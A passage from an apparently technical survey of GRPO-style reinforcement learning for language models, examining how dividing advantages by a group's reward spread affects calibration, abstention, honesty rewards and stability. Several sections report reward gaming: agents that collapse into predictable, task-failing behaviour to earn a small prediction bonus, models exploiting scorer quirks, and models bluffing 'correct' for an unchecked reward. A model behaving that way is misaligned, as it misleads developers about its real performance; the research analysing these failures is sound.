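2.5 × (average spread over prompts and training steps) < 1

The average spread therefore has to be below 0.4, which is the spread of a prompt with a success rate of 20% or 80%. The condition fails if nearly every prompt has a success rate near 50%, and holds once the model usually solves or usually fails many of them. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the left-hand side fell below 1 early in training and ended at 0.47.

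The guarantee is weaker evidence than it may look, because it compares upper limits, and a method with a worse limit can still be faster in practice. The proof also assumes that success rates are known exactly, that each prompt has one correct answer, and that learning one prompt doesn't affect the others. Ge and colleagues checked the last assumption and found it roughly true at the start of training but less so as training went on. Their measurements did support the link between curvature and reward variance, with a correlation of 0.41 when they measured both at the same point in training.

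The "step size" and the "difficulty bias" are the same factor, 1 / spread. Much of the dispute is about whether a developer's model can eventually solve every prompt or whether progress on some prompts comes at the expense of others. In the first case, training with or without the division has the same best outcome, and the factor only affects how quickly the model gets there. In the second, the factor also affects which prompts the model ends up solving.

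Bay and Yearick's simulation is close to the first. It gave each of 6,000 prompts its own adjustable number, so the prompts couldn't interfere with each other. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter had an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of that difference may come from larger steps, because the spread of right-or-wrong rewards never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division shrinks advantages nearly threefold in a group of eight with a single success, and up to about tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

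### What training runs have found

Ge and colleagues compared three rules with the same baseline and optimizer: dividing by the group's spread, dividing by the batch-wide spread, and not dividing. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The rules performed alike for about 100 steps. Many groups gave no training signal, and the rest had similar success rates, so their spreads were nearly equal. By step 300, training accuracy was higher when dividing by the group's spread than when not dividing, by about 3 points on easy prompts and 7 points on hard ones. The gap then narrowed but lasted until training ended at step 500.

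Dividing by the batch-wide spread also did worse than dividing by the group's spread. Both rules make updates larger overall, so larger updates can't explain why the group's spread did better.

The 7-billion-parameter results depended on the training data. On a harder set of problems, dividing by the group's spread again performed best and not dividing performed worst, though this was a single run. On a set the model had largely solved, the three rules ended within one standard deviation of each other across three runs. Ge and colleagues explain that few prompts still produced mixed groups, and those few were similar in difficulty.

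The French company Mistral compared the same three options while developing its first reasoning model. *Magistral* (2025) reports no significant difference in benchmark performance or in how answers grew longer. Mistral chose the batch-wide spread.

This needn't contradict the gains in the smaller model. Mistral had filtered its mathematics problems by difficulty, removing those that an earlier model never solved or solved too easily, then filtering again with a stronger model. This left 38,000 of 501,000 problems. Mistral also discarded silent groups during training. If the comparison used similarly filtered data, it included few of the very easy or very hard prompts, where the division makes the most difference.

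A smaller test also favored Dr. GRPO. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. The standard method reached 52.6% accuracy, and two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%. Dr. GRPO's lead is about as large as the difference between its two runs, and the model was still improving when training stopped.

In tests on problems with checkable answers, the effect of dividing by the group's spread ranged from nothing visible to a gain of several points. None of these tests found that it seriously harmed accuracy. The gains appeared where prompts differed in difficulty and many remained unsolved, as the step-size argument predicts. But most of the evidence for the gains is training accuracy from one research group.

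### Difficulty moves while the model trains

As a model masters more prompts, more of its groups become silent. Bay and Yearick calculated how many groups would be silent at the Big-Math success rates:

| Answers per group | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Larger groups help less and less, because Llama had solved 7.2% of the problems on all 64 attempts and 4.0% on none.

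In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the share of silent groups as they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, and it rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and then fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. They attribute this to what they call signal exhaustion. That fits the plateau well but explains the decline less directly, because a silent group doesn't push the model in any direction. Noise may contribute to the decline, since fewer and fewer groups determine each update.

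*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling to prevent this. DAPO, a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the division by the group's spread but replaces silent groups with groups from new prompts until the batch is full. With Tan and colleagues' percentages, an ordinary batch of 512 groups would contain about 307 useful ones early in training and 159 late in training. A DAPO batch would always contain 512 useful groups, but late in training DAPO would have to sample about 1,650 groups to fill it.

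In ByteDance's tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, five changes together raised the AIME score from 30% to 50%. Dynamic sampling gave the largest single gain, from 42% to 50%, but ByteDance added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order. The extra sampling adds less time than one might expect because, in many systems, the whole batch already waits for a few very long answers. DAPO reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling than without it.

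*Reinforce-Ada* objects that discarding silent groups biases training towards "a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems". This accurately describes the batch. DAPO samples 16 answers per prompt, so a prompt with a 5% success rate passes the filter only 56% of the time, while one with a 50% success rate almost always passes. But filtering doesn't reduce the hard prompt's share of the total push, as the dynamic sampling example in the third section showed.

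Filtering does change how the batch develops over time. Places that would have gone to prompts the model has mastered go instead to prompts it still sometimes fails, so the model learns from different prompts as it improves. This is good for training, but it hides progress, because a filtered batch always contains both right and wrong answers, however good or bad the model is. A developer should therefore log how many groups the filter discards for having only right answers and how many for having only wrong ones.

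### Overconfident forecasts

With right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes how much a prompt counts but not which kind of answer training favors. Whatever the rest of the group did, a correct answer gets a higher advantage than a wrong answer would have gotten in its place. An answer that is more likely to be correct therefore has a higher advantage on average, with or without the division. When the size of the reward matters, the division can change which kind of answer training favors.

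In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict partly random events. The model outputs the probability that an event will happen, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model's probability equals the true one.

The first test used 10,000 made-up questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The model was very small and only had to choose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. In the second test, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell, and laboratory results determined the reward. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

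| Method | Calibration error, made-up data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the made-up data, GRPO trained the model to answer 0.99 whenever the true probability was above one half and 0.01 whenever it was below. The other three methods produced well-calibrated models. Accuracy was practically the same for all four because it depends only on which side of one half a prediction falls, so a benchmark that measured only accuracy would not have revealed GRPO's miscalibration.

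A small example shows the cause. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of a group predicts 0.7 while the other half predicts 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 earns 0.25 more than 0.7. If it doesn't, 0.9 earns 1.10 less. On average, 0.9 is worse by

0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 ≈ −0.15

Without the division, training favors the accurate prediction. But all the predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome, so the spread is small when the event happens and large when it doesn't. After the division, the prediction that scores better gets +1 and the other gets −1 in both cases. The average advantage of predicting 0.9 becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training now favors overconfidence. By the same arithmetic, predicting 0.99 then beats predicting 0.9.

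In this example, dividing by the spread preserves how often a prediction wins but discards how much it wins by. Rank-based rewards have the same weakness, as Yu's example of the option with rare, large losses showed. Bereket and Leskovec describe the general case, in which GRPO divides the gains and losses under each outcome by the spread for that outcome. As a model's predictions cluster on one side of 0.5, the penalty for being wrong there is divided by the larger spread, which makes the model even more confident.

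The error isn't always overconfidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. For a fixed body of evidence and very large groups, they show that the division moves the best prediction from the true probabilities to

new target for an outcome ∝ (its true probability) / (spread of the rewards when it happens)

If three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their spreads are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, dividing by the spread changes the targets to 71%, 21% and 7%. Other spreads could flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues also tested the division on a 106-billion-parameter model that searches for news and forecasts real events. The model's probabilities were worse with the division, but it picked the most likely outcome about as accurately as without it.

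### Rewards that pay for honesty

Developers can use the size of a reward to encourage honesty as well as calibration. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a model that reads a program and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and supplies an input on which it fails. A checker can confirm that the program fails on that input, but tests can never fully confirm that a program is correct. The model therefore receives a reward of b whenever it calls a program correct, without any check. It receives r for a bug report that the checker accepts and nothing for one that the checker rejects.

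On a buggy program, the model can bluff by calling it correct, which always earns b. Or it can look for a failing input, which earns r with probability p, where p is the share of its attempts that the checker accepts. If advantages are rewards minus the group's mean, a group with both kinds of answer favors the honest attempt on average when

p × r / b > 1

This leaves out the programs that are correct. On those, training rightly reinforces the verdict "correct", but this also makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct. A training step makes the model more honest only if p × r / b exceeds 1 + κ, where κ measures this side effect and p now gives more weight to programs on which the model's verdicts still vary. The side effect weakens as the model's verdicts on correct programs become more consistent.

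Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simpler condition on two code models, several versions of a logic task, and school mathematics problems on which the model could say "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if, by the end, the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of cases. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Most runs with a ratio well below 1 did, but a run just below 1 could recover, because training under the checker also raised p. One logic model with p = 0.77 collapsed at a ratio of 0.80 and recovered in all four runs at 0.95. When the researchers replaced the checker with random rewards, which had the same average size at the start but were no longer higher for better attempts, all four runs at 0.95 collapsed.

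Rewarding bug reports too heavily also failed. At a ratio of 3, the two code models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy.

None of these experiments divided by the group's spread. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that doing so would lower the logic model's threshold ratio, with p = 0.77 and groups of eight, from about 1 to 0.77, where r equals b. The model would then learn to make honest attempts at some ratios where bluffing earns more.

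To see how, let a bluff pay 1 and an accepted attempt 1.1. With p = 0.77, an attempt earns 0.85 on average, so bluffing pays better. Now compare two groups with four bluffs and four attempts each:

| Group | Attempts' combined advantage, without division | Attempts' combined advantage, with division |
|---|---|---|
| All four attempts accepted | +0.20 | +4.0 |
| Three accepted, one rejected | −0.35 | −1.0 |

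The rewards in the first group differ by only 0.1, so dividing by their tiny spread magnifies the difference. In the second group, the rejected attempt makes the spread seven times as large, which reduces its own penalty. As a result, a frequent small gain outweighs a rarer large loss, as it did with the forecasts.

Here the distortion happens to favor honesty, but nobody has tested this prediction by training a model with the division. The new threshold also depends on the group's size and on how much p varies between programs, so a developer who had chosen b and r carefully would no longer know which behavior they were rewarding.

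Dividing by the group's spread can also make the size of a penalty irrelevant. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −4. Answering then raises the expected reward only if the model is more than 80% sure. If seven of eight samples abstain and the eighth answers wrongly, its group-normalized advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 1, 4 or 100. If the eighth answered correctly instead, its advantage would be +2.65. Training therefore encourages answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure, as if the penalty were 1.

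*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) derives this result for groups in which few samples answer. On questions where the model is more than half sure but not sure enough to justify risking the penalty, the push reverses once answers become more common. Under idealized assumptions, the share of samples that answer such questions settles at roughly 1/G, where G is the group's size, so how often the model abstains on them depends on the group's size and not on the penalty.

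If one answer in a group of eight is dangerous and the other seven earn equal rewards, making the safety penalty ten times larger leaves the dangerous answer's label at −2.65. A developer therefore can't use the size of the penalty to train the model to treat one kind of violation as much worse than another.

### When the division helps

The case for dividing by the group's spread is strongest when a checker marks answers right or wrong, prompts vary widely in difficulty, and the model still fails many of them. Dividing then speeds up learning on hard prompts without changing which answers training favors. It probably makes little difference if a developer has already removed the easiest and hardest prompts.

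A developer should not divide by the group's spread when the size of the reward is meaningful, as with probabilities, penalties for wrong answers, or different rewards for different verdicts. In these cases, subtracting the mean is enough. If the updates need rescaling, dividing by the spread of a large batch is safer, because one prompt's outcome hardly affects it. Dividing by the group's spread also requires caution when judges score answers from 1 to 10, since it can magnify trivial differences between answers that are about equally bad.

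For a borderline case, the best test is to train the same model with and without the division, tuning the step size separately for each. Besides accuracy, the comparison should include calibration, how often the model abstains, and separate success rates on easy and hard prompts, since the division has affected these measures.

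## What happens when every answer in the batch is bad, or every answer is good?

Subtracting the mean can give a bad answer a positive advantage or a good answer a negative one. This happens most easily when a group contains only bad answers or only good ones. Suppose a judge scores answers from −1 to 1, and any score below zero is a failure. On a hard prompt, seven of eight answers score −0.9 and one scores −0.5. The mean is −0.85, so the answer scoring −0.5 gets an advantage of +0.35. Dividing by the spread never changes the sign, so training makes this failed answer more likely.

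Dividing by the group's spread raises that advantage to +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight would get. It would still be +2.65 if the best answer had scored −0.899 instead of −0.5. Ranks have the same problem, since *GOPO* gives the top answer +2 however bad the group is.

### A floor under the baseline

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, found such labels in a real training run. They were training verifiers, which are models that check other models' answers. Each verifier read a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and rated each answer −2, −1, 1 or 2, where 2 meant "very confident" that it was correct. The reward depended on how far apart the two ratings were:

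| Verifier's ratings | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer 3 or 4 points higher | 1 |
| Correct answer 1 or 2 points higher | 0.5 |
| Equal, or incorrect answer up to 2 points higher | −1 |
| Incorrect answer 3 or 4 points higher | −2 |

A positive reward therefore means that the verifier preferred the correct answer, whatever the rest of its group did. In one example, the verifier rated a correct program −1 and a faulty one 1, and received a reward of −1 for this mistake. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so the mistaken verdict got an advantage of +0.125. Seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would produce that mean. In a typical batch from early in training, 18% of the outputs failed but still had a positive advantage.

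Garg and colleagues' remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below a fixed floor:

baseline = the larger of (floor, group mean)

The floor is the lowest reward that counts as correct, which was zero for the verifiers. In the opening example, the answer scoring −0.5 now gets a label of −0.5 and the others get −0.9. If all eight answers fail equally badly, they all get negative labels, whereas GRPO would give them zeros. Once the group's mean rises above the floor, the method is the same as GRPO. About 30% of samples used the group's mean early in training, and about 80% did by the end.

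The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem:

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | With the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

The floor lowered scores by about 1.5 points in the domain the verifier had trained on. In the other domain, it raised them by 1.5 points after training on coding and by practically nothing after training on mathematics. Garg and colleagues conclude that the floor makes verifiers generalize better. The coding run supports this, but the evidence for such a broad claim is thin.

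The floor also slowed learning on hard problems. Halfway through training on coding, the verifier with the floor was right at least once in 16 attempts on 75.6% of hard coding problems, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end they were almost level, at 80.9% and 81.7%, partly because GRPO had got worse. The slow start was probably due to the floor weakening the reward for rare successes. If seven outputs get −1 and one gets 1, the success is given +1.75 under GRPO but only +1 with the floor.

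The developer still has to choose the floor, a choice that Garg and colleagues call "inherently open". Zero was a natural floor for the verifiers. For judges with poorly calibrated scores, Garg and colleagues suggest a value close to both the nominal pass mark and the model's average reward on prompts of medium difficulty. But those two values can be far apart, and a floor taken from the model's own average is not an independent standard of correctness.

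### When rewarding the least bad answer is sound

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reply to the complaint that GRPO rewards failures. The paper describes a way to teach reasoning during pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. The model writes a short "thought" before predicting the next token. The reward is how much higher the log-probability of the actual next token is than under a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If every thought in a group makes the prediction worse, every reward is negative, but the least harmful thought still gets a positive advantage.

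Their example has four thoughts, each with a probability of 25%. The advantages are rewards minus the group's mean, multiplied by 4/3 as in the leave-one-out method:

| Reward | Advantage | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.33 | 21% |
| −0.60 | −0.07 | 24% |
| −0.50 | +0.07 | 26% |
| −0.30 | +0.33 | 29% |

The average reward rises from −0.550 to −0.528. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average update points in the direction that increases the expected reward, even if all the rewards are negative.

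The same arithmetic makes CoRPO's floor look less important for training. With a floor of zero, all four thoughts would get negative advantages. But if we keep the factor of 4/3, the update produces the same four probabilities, because they must add up to one, so lowering every advantage by the same amount has no effect. In practice, a group contains only a few of the answers a model could write, so lowering all their advantages shifts probability to answers outside the group, which may encourage exploration. Averaged over many groups, though, a constant baseline doesn't change the direction of training. CoRPO therefore mainly changes the noise on prompts where the group's mean is always below the floor. It can change the average direction where the mean is sometimes above the floor and sometimes below, because the baseline then depends on the answers.

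Updating toward higher-reward answers doesn't guarantee reaching a good one. In the example, the best thought's reward rises from −0.30 to −0.10 and then to +0.05 over three updates, and the average reward reaches −0.224. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose those increases for illustration, and the update rule alone doesn't produce them. If the four rewards stayed at their original values, three updates would bring the average only to −0.487, and no number of updates could bring it above −0.30.

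The reply works if the model keeps sampling new answers and the reward rises as answers get closer to correct. Suppose the reward for a program is the share of tests it passes. A program that passes three tests out of ten gets a positive label when the others in its batch pass none. Once the model's programs often pass five, the same program gets a negative label. The early label was useful because it moved the model towards programs that work.

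If a developer labels a batch once and trains a monitor on it, no later batch corrects the early labels, and the program that passed three tests remains labelled as good work. The reply also fails if the reward measures something other than progress towards a correct answer. When every answer is wrong, the scores could differ only because the judge prefers assertive answers, and training would then make the wrong answers more assertive.

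### A small bonus that took over

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied a reward that looked too small to do any harm. The main experiments used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent does household tasks in at most 50 steps. The agent earned 10 for completing a task and nothing for failing. Because successes were rare, Wang added a bonus for predicting the next observation, such as where the agent would be and whether it would see any objects. A program scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the bonus was

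bonus = 0.1 × (this prediction's score − the previous prediction's score)

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the difference between the last score and the first. The total bonus therefore cannot exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

GRPO's division by the spread removes this safeguard. In a group where every attempt fails and the bonus accounts for nearly all the variation, the bonus's coefficient λ (0.1 in the formula above) cancels out of the advantages. The same invariance protects them from a judge who halves every score, but here it prevents a developer from making the bonus less important. The table uses made-up rewards for groups of four attempts:

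| Group | Rewards | Best attempt's advantage, without division | With division |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail, λ = 0.1 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 | +0.03 | +1.60 |
| All fail, λ = 0.01 | 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.006 | +0.003 | +1.60 |
| One succeeds | 0, 0, 0, 10 | +7.5 | +1.73 |

After the division, the best predictor among four failures gets almost the same label as an attempt that completed the task.

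Wang's software computed the mean and spread over the rewards from every step of the four attempts, up to 200 in all, whereas the table uses one total per attempt. The bonuses still fluctuate from step to step even if they nearly cancel over a whole attempt. In groups where every attempt failed, advantages reached 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the spread.

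Wang tested the cancellation with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, showing no trend as the coefficient increased tenfold. The success rate fell to between 0% and 1% in all three runs.

The study lists 74 training runs, a few of them unfinished, on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Eleven runs in ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online store, kept both the bonus and the division throughout, and all eleven collapsed. In a third, synthetic environment, where the model hardly ever succeeded anyway, training stalled instead.

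In ALFWorld, the 4B model's success rate rose to 34.4% at training step 25, began to fall around step 45, and was zero by step 85. The 8B model's success rate peaked at 40.6% and reached zero by step 65. By then, the agents predicted their next observation perfectly and used all 50 steps of an episode without completing a task.

Wang replayed 12 attempts by the collapsed 1.7B model and compared them with 12 by a healthy model of the same size. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per attempt instead of 4.6, and it repeated its previous action 93% of the time instead of 21%. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent, so a monitor that checked only for valid actions would have rated the collapsed agent higher.

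The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about theories that the brain tries to minimize surprise: why don't people stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens? Wang's agents did something similar. Their predictable behavior led to fewer successes and therefore more groups in which every attempt failed, and in those groups prediction determined the labels. In a run with eight attempts per task, the share of such groups eventually reached 100%.

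### What stopped the collapse

The clearest experiment changed only the division. Wang retested the final 4B models on 140 tasks:

| Training of the 4B model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus, with division (average of three runs) | 44.1% |
| Bonus, with division (two runs) | 0.7% and 0.0% |
| Bonus, without division | 52.9% |
| No bonus, without division | 57.9% |
| Bonus, with division, skipping groups where every attempt failed | 40.7% |

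Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the model still did no better with the bonus than without it. In WebShop, success was 60.0% without the bonus, 0.5% with the bonus and the division, and 57.5% with the bonus but no division. The collapse can happen even if some answers in each group earn credit. WebShop gives partial scores, and it was enough that these varied little compared with the bonus.

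These results fit Hatamizadeh and colleagues' argument, which applies to advantages that are not divided by the group's spread. A success is worth 10 and the bonus at most 0.1, so an agent that gives up successes for better predictions lowers its average reward. Subtracting the mean preserves that trade-off, but dividing each group by its own spread does not, and training can then lower the average of the reward the developer wrote.

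Skipping groups in which every answer failed also prevented the collapse. Wang calls this a partial rescue because, in small tests during training, the model succeeded 39.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the run without the bonus. On the 140-task test, the same two runs scored 40.7% and 42.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. Skipping these groups may therefore work better than Wang suggests, although variation in the bonus can still affect groups with only one or two successes.

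Larger groups didn't prevent the collapse. Success reached zero at step 85 with four attempts per task, step 135 with eight, and step 80 with sixteen. Three methods that don't divide by the group's spread didn't collapse with the bonus: PPO, a leave-one-out baseline, and REINFORCE++, which divides by the spread of the whole batch. Each result comes from a single run, but they suggest that the collapse comes from dividing by the spread of a small set of related attempts.

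The model also collapses only if it can learn how to earn the bonus. When Wang replaced the bonus with random numbers that varied by the same amount, success fell to 23.4%, but the model never collapsed because the amplified noise didn't push it toward any particular behavior.

Fading the bonus out before performance began to fall preserved a success rate of about 40%, whereas a slower fade ended in collapse. Wang also trained a collapsed agent for another 50 steps without the division, and it failed every test task. The agent had no successes left to learn from, so a developer has to catch the problem early. Wang's warning rule combines three signs: less varied outputs, at least 95% prediction accuracy, and attempts that use at least 95% of the allowed steps. It flagged three new collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance and raised at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

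Another option is to keep prediction out of the reward and teach it with ordinary supervised training. The 4B model then averaged 59.5% over three runs. It did at least as well when the texts it learned to predict were shuffled or random, so the gain didn't come from learning about the environment. At 8B, two of three runs with the real texts collapsed to zero. Moving a signal out of the relative label avoids the cancellation but doesn't guarantee stable training.

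Most of these results come from single runs with one family of models and one kind of bonus. But the division's role in the collapse is unusually well supported, because the cancellation follows from the algebra and removing the division prevented the collapse in two environments.

Normalization can also turn tiny score differences into a strong training signal for models that generate images. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this "illusory advantage". If four images score 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.806, the best one gets +1.60 after normalization, just like the best predictor in the table above. The model is then trained on differences too small to matter and learns to exploit quirks of the scorer. The paper's method instead compares the images in pairs and uses each image's share of wins as its reward. This helps if the comparisons are more reliable than tiny differences between scores. But one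 image will usually win most often even if all of them are bad or equally good.

### Correct answers with negative labels

When every answer in a group is good, the answers are still scored relative to one another. Garg and colleagues want this. If seven verifier outputs earn 1 for a confident correct verdict and one earns 0.5 for a hesitant correct verdict, the hesitant one gets a relative score of −0.44, and training pushes the model towards confidence in correct answers. This causes trouble when the model needs to keep the differences between correct answers.

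*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports this problem in the training of Metis-1.6, a pair of language models. To shorten the answers of a version trained for reasoning, Vollmer compared the lengths of the correct answers in each group. A correct answer received a reward of 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if it was longer, while a wrong answer received 0. The advantage was the reward minus the group's mean, divided by a scale computed over the whole batch.

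If half of the correct answers are long, a correct answer earns 0.75 on average. With a success rate of p, the group's mean is 0.75p, and a long correct answer's advantage before scaling is

0.5 − 0.75p

This is negative when p is above two thirds. In groups of 16, the advantages are:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.81 | +0.31 | −0.19 |
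| 10 | +0.53 | +0.03 | −0.47 |
| 12 | +0.44 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| 16 | +0.25 | −0.25 | none |

On hard prompts, long correct answers gain probability at the expense of wrong ones. As the wrong answers disappear, short and long correct answers are increasingly compared only with each other. When all 16 answers are correct, only length affects the labels.

More generally, if long correct answers lose a share λ of their reward and a share q of the correct answers are short, the long ones get a negative advantage when

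p > (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − q))

If half of the correct answers were short, reducing the penalty from 50% to 10% would raise the threshold from 67% to 95%. No positive penalty eliminates the problem, because the threshold always stays below 100%.

Vollmer tested the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the February 2026 HMMT mathematics competition:

| Stage of the reasoning training | GPQA Diamond | HMMT | Median tokens on GPQA Diamond |
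|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 35.9% | 12.1% | 978 |
| Step 40 | 43.9% | 36.4% | 1,122 |
| Step 50 | 41.4% | 42.4% | 1,002 |
| Step 78 | 34.3% | 24.2% | 676 |

By step 78, the average success rate in the training groups had passed 56.7%, and the easier groups were above two thirds. Vollmer attributes the decline to negative labels on valid solutions of roughly 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. The timing fits this explanation, and the good results at step 40 show that fairly short reasoning wasn't harmful in itself. But GPQA accuracy was already slipping by step 50, and the HMMT drop, from 14 problems solved to 8, was measured on only 33 problems. There was also no otherwise identical run without the negative labels.

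The remedy takes one line of code:

advantage of a correct answer = the larger of (0, its usual advantage)

Wrong answers score 0, which is never above the group's mean, so with this clamp the sign of a label never contradicts the checker. *From Absolute to Relative* has a similar safeguard. Vollmer used the clamp when training the versions for code, general knowledge and tool use. The general-knowledge version improved from 12.1% to 33.3% on HMMT, but it was trained on different data. Vollmer never reran the reasoning version with the clamp, so we don't know whether the clamp would have prevented the decline.

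The clamp also doesn't remove the preference for short answers. When all 16 answers are correct, the short ones get +0.25 and the long ones 0. Making the short ones more likely still takes probability away from the long ones, although the difference between their labels is half as large as it was without the clamp. In a group with 12 correct answers, the clamp reduces the difference only from 0.50 to 0.44.

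The length standard is also relative, which causes another problem. As the model's answers get shorter, the median falls, so nearly half of the correct answers usually count as long, however short they have become. A fixed limit, such as no penalty below 2,000 tokens, would end the pressure to shorten answers once they were short enough. The limit would probably have to vary with the type of problem, since a proof needs more space than a multiple-choice question.

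### Letting correctness decide the sign

The same reversal can happen whenever a developer adds other rewards to the one for correctness. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) study it in *GDEPO*, using models that write proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Developers may want a proof to be short and free of repetition as well as correct. Yan and colleagues prove that if the correct answers' average total reward is below the group's average, at least one correct answer must have a negative advantage.

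The proof is right, but its condition, that the correct answers earn less on average than the wrong ones, is much stricter than necessary. Yan and colleagues also wrongly say that a correct answer can get a negative advantage only under this condition. In Vollmer's group with 12 correct answers, those answers earn an average reward of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the whole group, yet the long correct ones get an advantage of −0.06.

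The exact condition is simple. Let correctness be worth α, and call everything else in the reward the extras. A correct answer gets a negative advantage when

group's average extras − this answer's extras > α × (1 − p)

If correctness is worth 1 point and half of the group is correct, a correct answer scores below the group average when its extras are more than 0.5 below average. If 90% of the group is correct, a shortfall of more than 0.1 is enough, and if the whole group is correct, any shortfall is. Giving correctness more weight therefore helps in mixed groups but not when every answer is correct.

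GDEPO lets correctness decide the sign and the extras decide only the size. It rescales the extras so that the lowest total in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If an answer's rescaled extras are e, then

advantage of a correct answer = e

advantage of a wrong answer = −(1 − e)

No wrong answer can get a positive advantage, even if every answer in the group is wrong. The best-presented wrong answer gets 0 and the worst-presented one gets −1.

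Yan and colleagues compared three ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter model. The tests were MiniF2F, which contains high-school competition problems, and PutnamBench, which contains 644 university-level ones:

| Training method | MiniF2F solved | Average tokens on MiniF2F | PutnamBench solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 84.8% | 9,641 | 27 |
| GRPO, correctness plus extras | 83.2% | 7,903 | 24 |
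| Correctness sets the sign | 85.3% | 9,008 | 31 |

With ordinary GRPO, the extras shortened the proofs but also reduced the number of correct ones. GDEPO's rule avoided that loss, but kept only about a third of the reduction in length on MiniF2F. The comparison is not quite fair, because Yan and colleagues chose the proportion of especially hard training problems that worked best for each method, which was 30% for GDEPO's rule and 20% for the two GRPO runs. The complete GDEPO method solved 46 PutnamBench problems. It also kept sampling when every proof in a group was wrong and trained longer on the successes it then found, and these additions contributed more of the gain than the rule for the sign.

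When a group's success rate is above a chosen threshold, GDEPO stops applying this rule and uses group-normalized advantages based only on the extras. Yan and colleagues intend this to improve the quality of proofs that are already reliably correct. But a correct proof that is longer than average can then get a negative advantage, as in Metis-1.6. Under the formula, a short wrong proof in the same group can get a positive one. If some problems need long proofs, a developer should apply the rule at every success rate or use Vollmer's clamp.

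## Which answers should be compared with one another?

Developers choose which answers to compare. GRPO compares answers to a single prompt, while other methods pool all the answers in a training batch or sort the prompts by difficulty first. A larger pool gives steadier statistics, whereas small groups often give poor estimates of how well a model usually does, as Yang and colleagues stressed. But pooling across prompts also compares answers that were not alternatives to each other.

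### Pooling an easy prompt with a hard one

Suppose a model writes ten answers to an easy prompt and gets nine right, then writes ten to a hard prompt and gets one right. Each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0. If a pipeline pools all twenty answers, the baseline is their average score, 0.5, so every correct answer gets +0.5 and every wrong one gets −0.5. Training then encourages nine of the ten easy answers and discourages nine of the ten hard ones. If the pipeline compared answers only with others to the same prompt, a correct easy answer would get only +0.1, and the correct hard answer would get +0.9.

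With right-or-wrong rewards, pooling never gives a label the wrong sign. It even helps when all the answers to a prompt are wrong, because they get negative labels instead of zeros. But pooling can give labels the wrong sign when scores are graded. If three easy answers score 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 and three hard ones score 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21, the baseline is again 0.5. The worst easy answer gets +0.29 and the best hard answer gets −0.29.

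*Stratified GRPO* (2025), a study of search agents, derives the relation for any batch that divides into strata, such as prompts:

pooled advantage = advantage within the stratum + (stratum mean − pooled mean)

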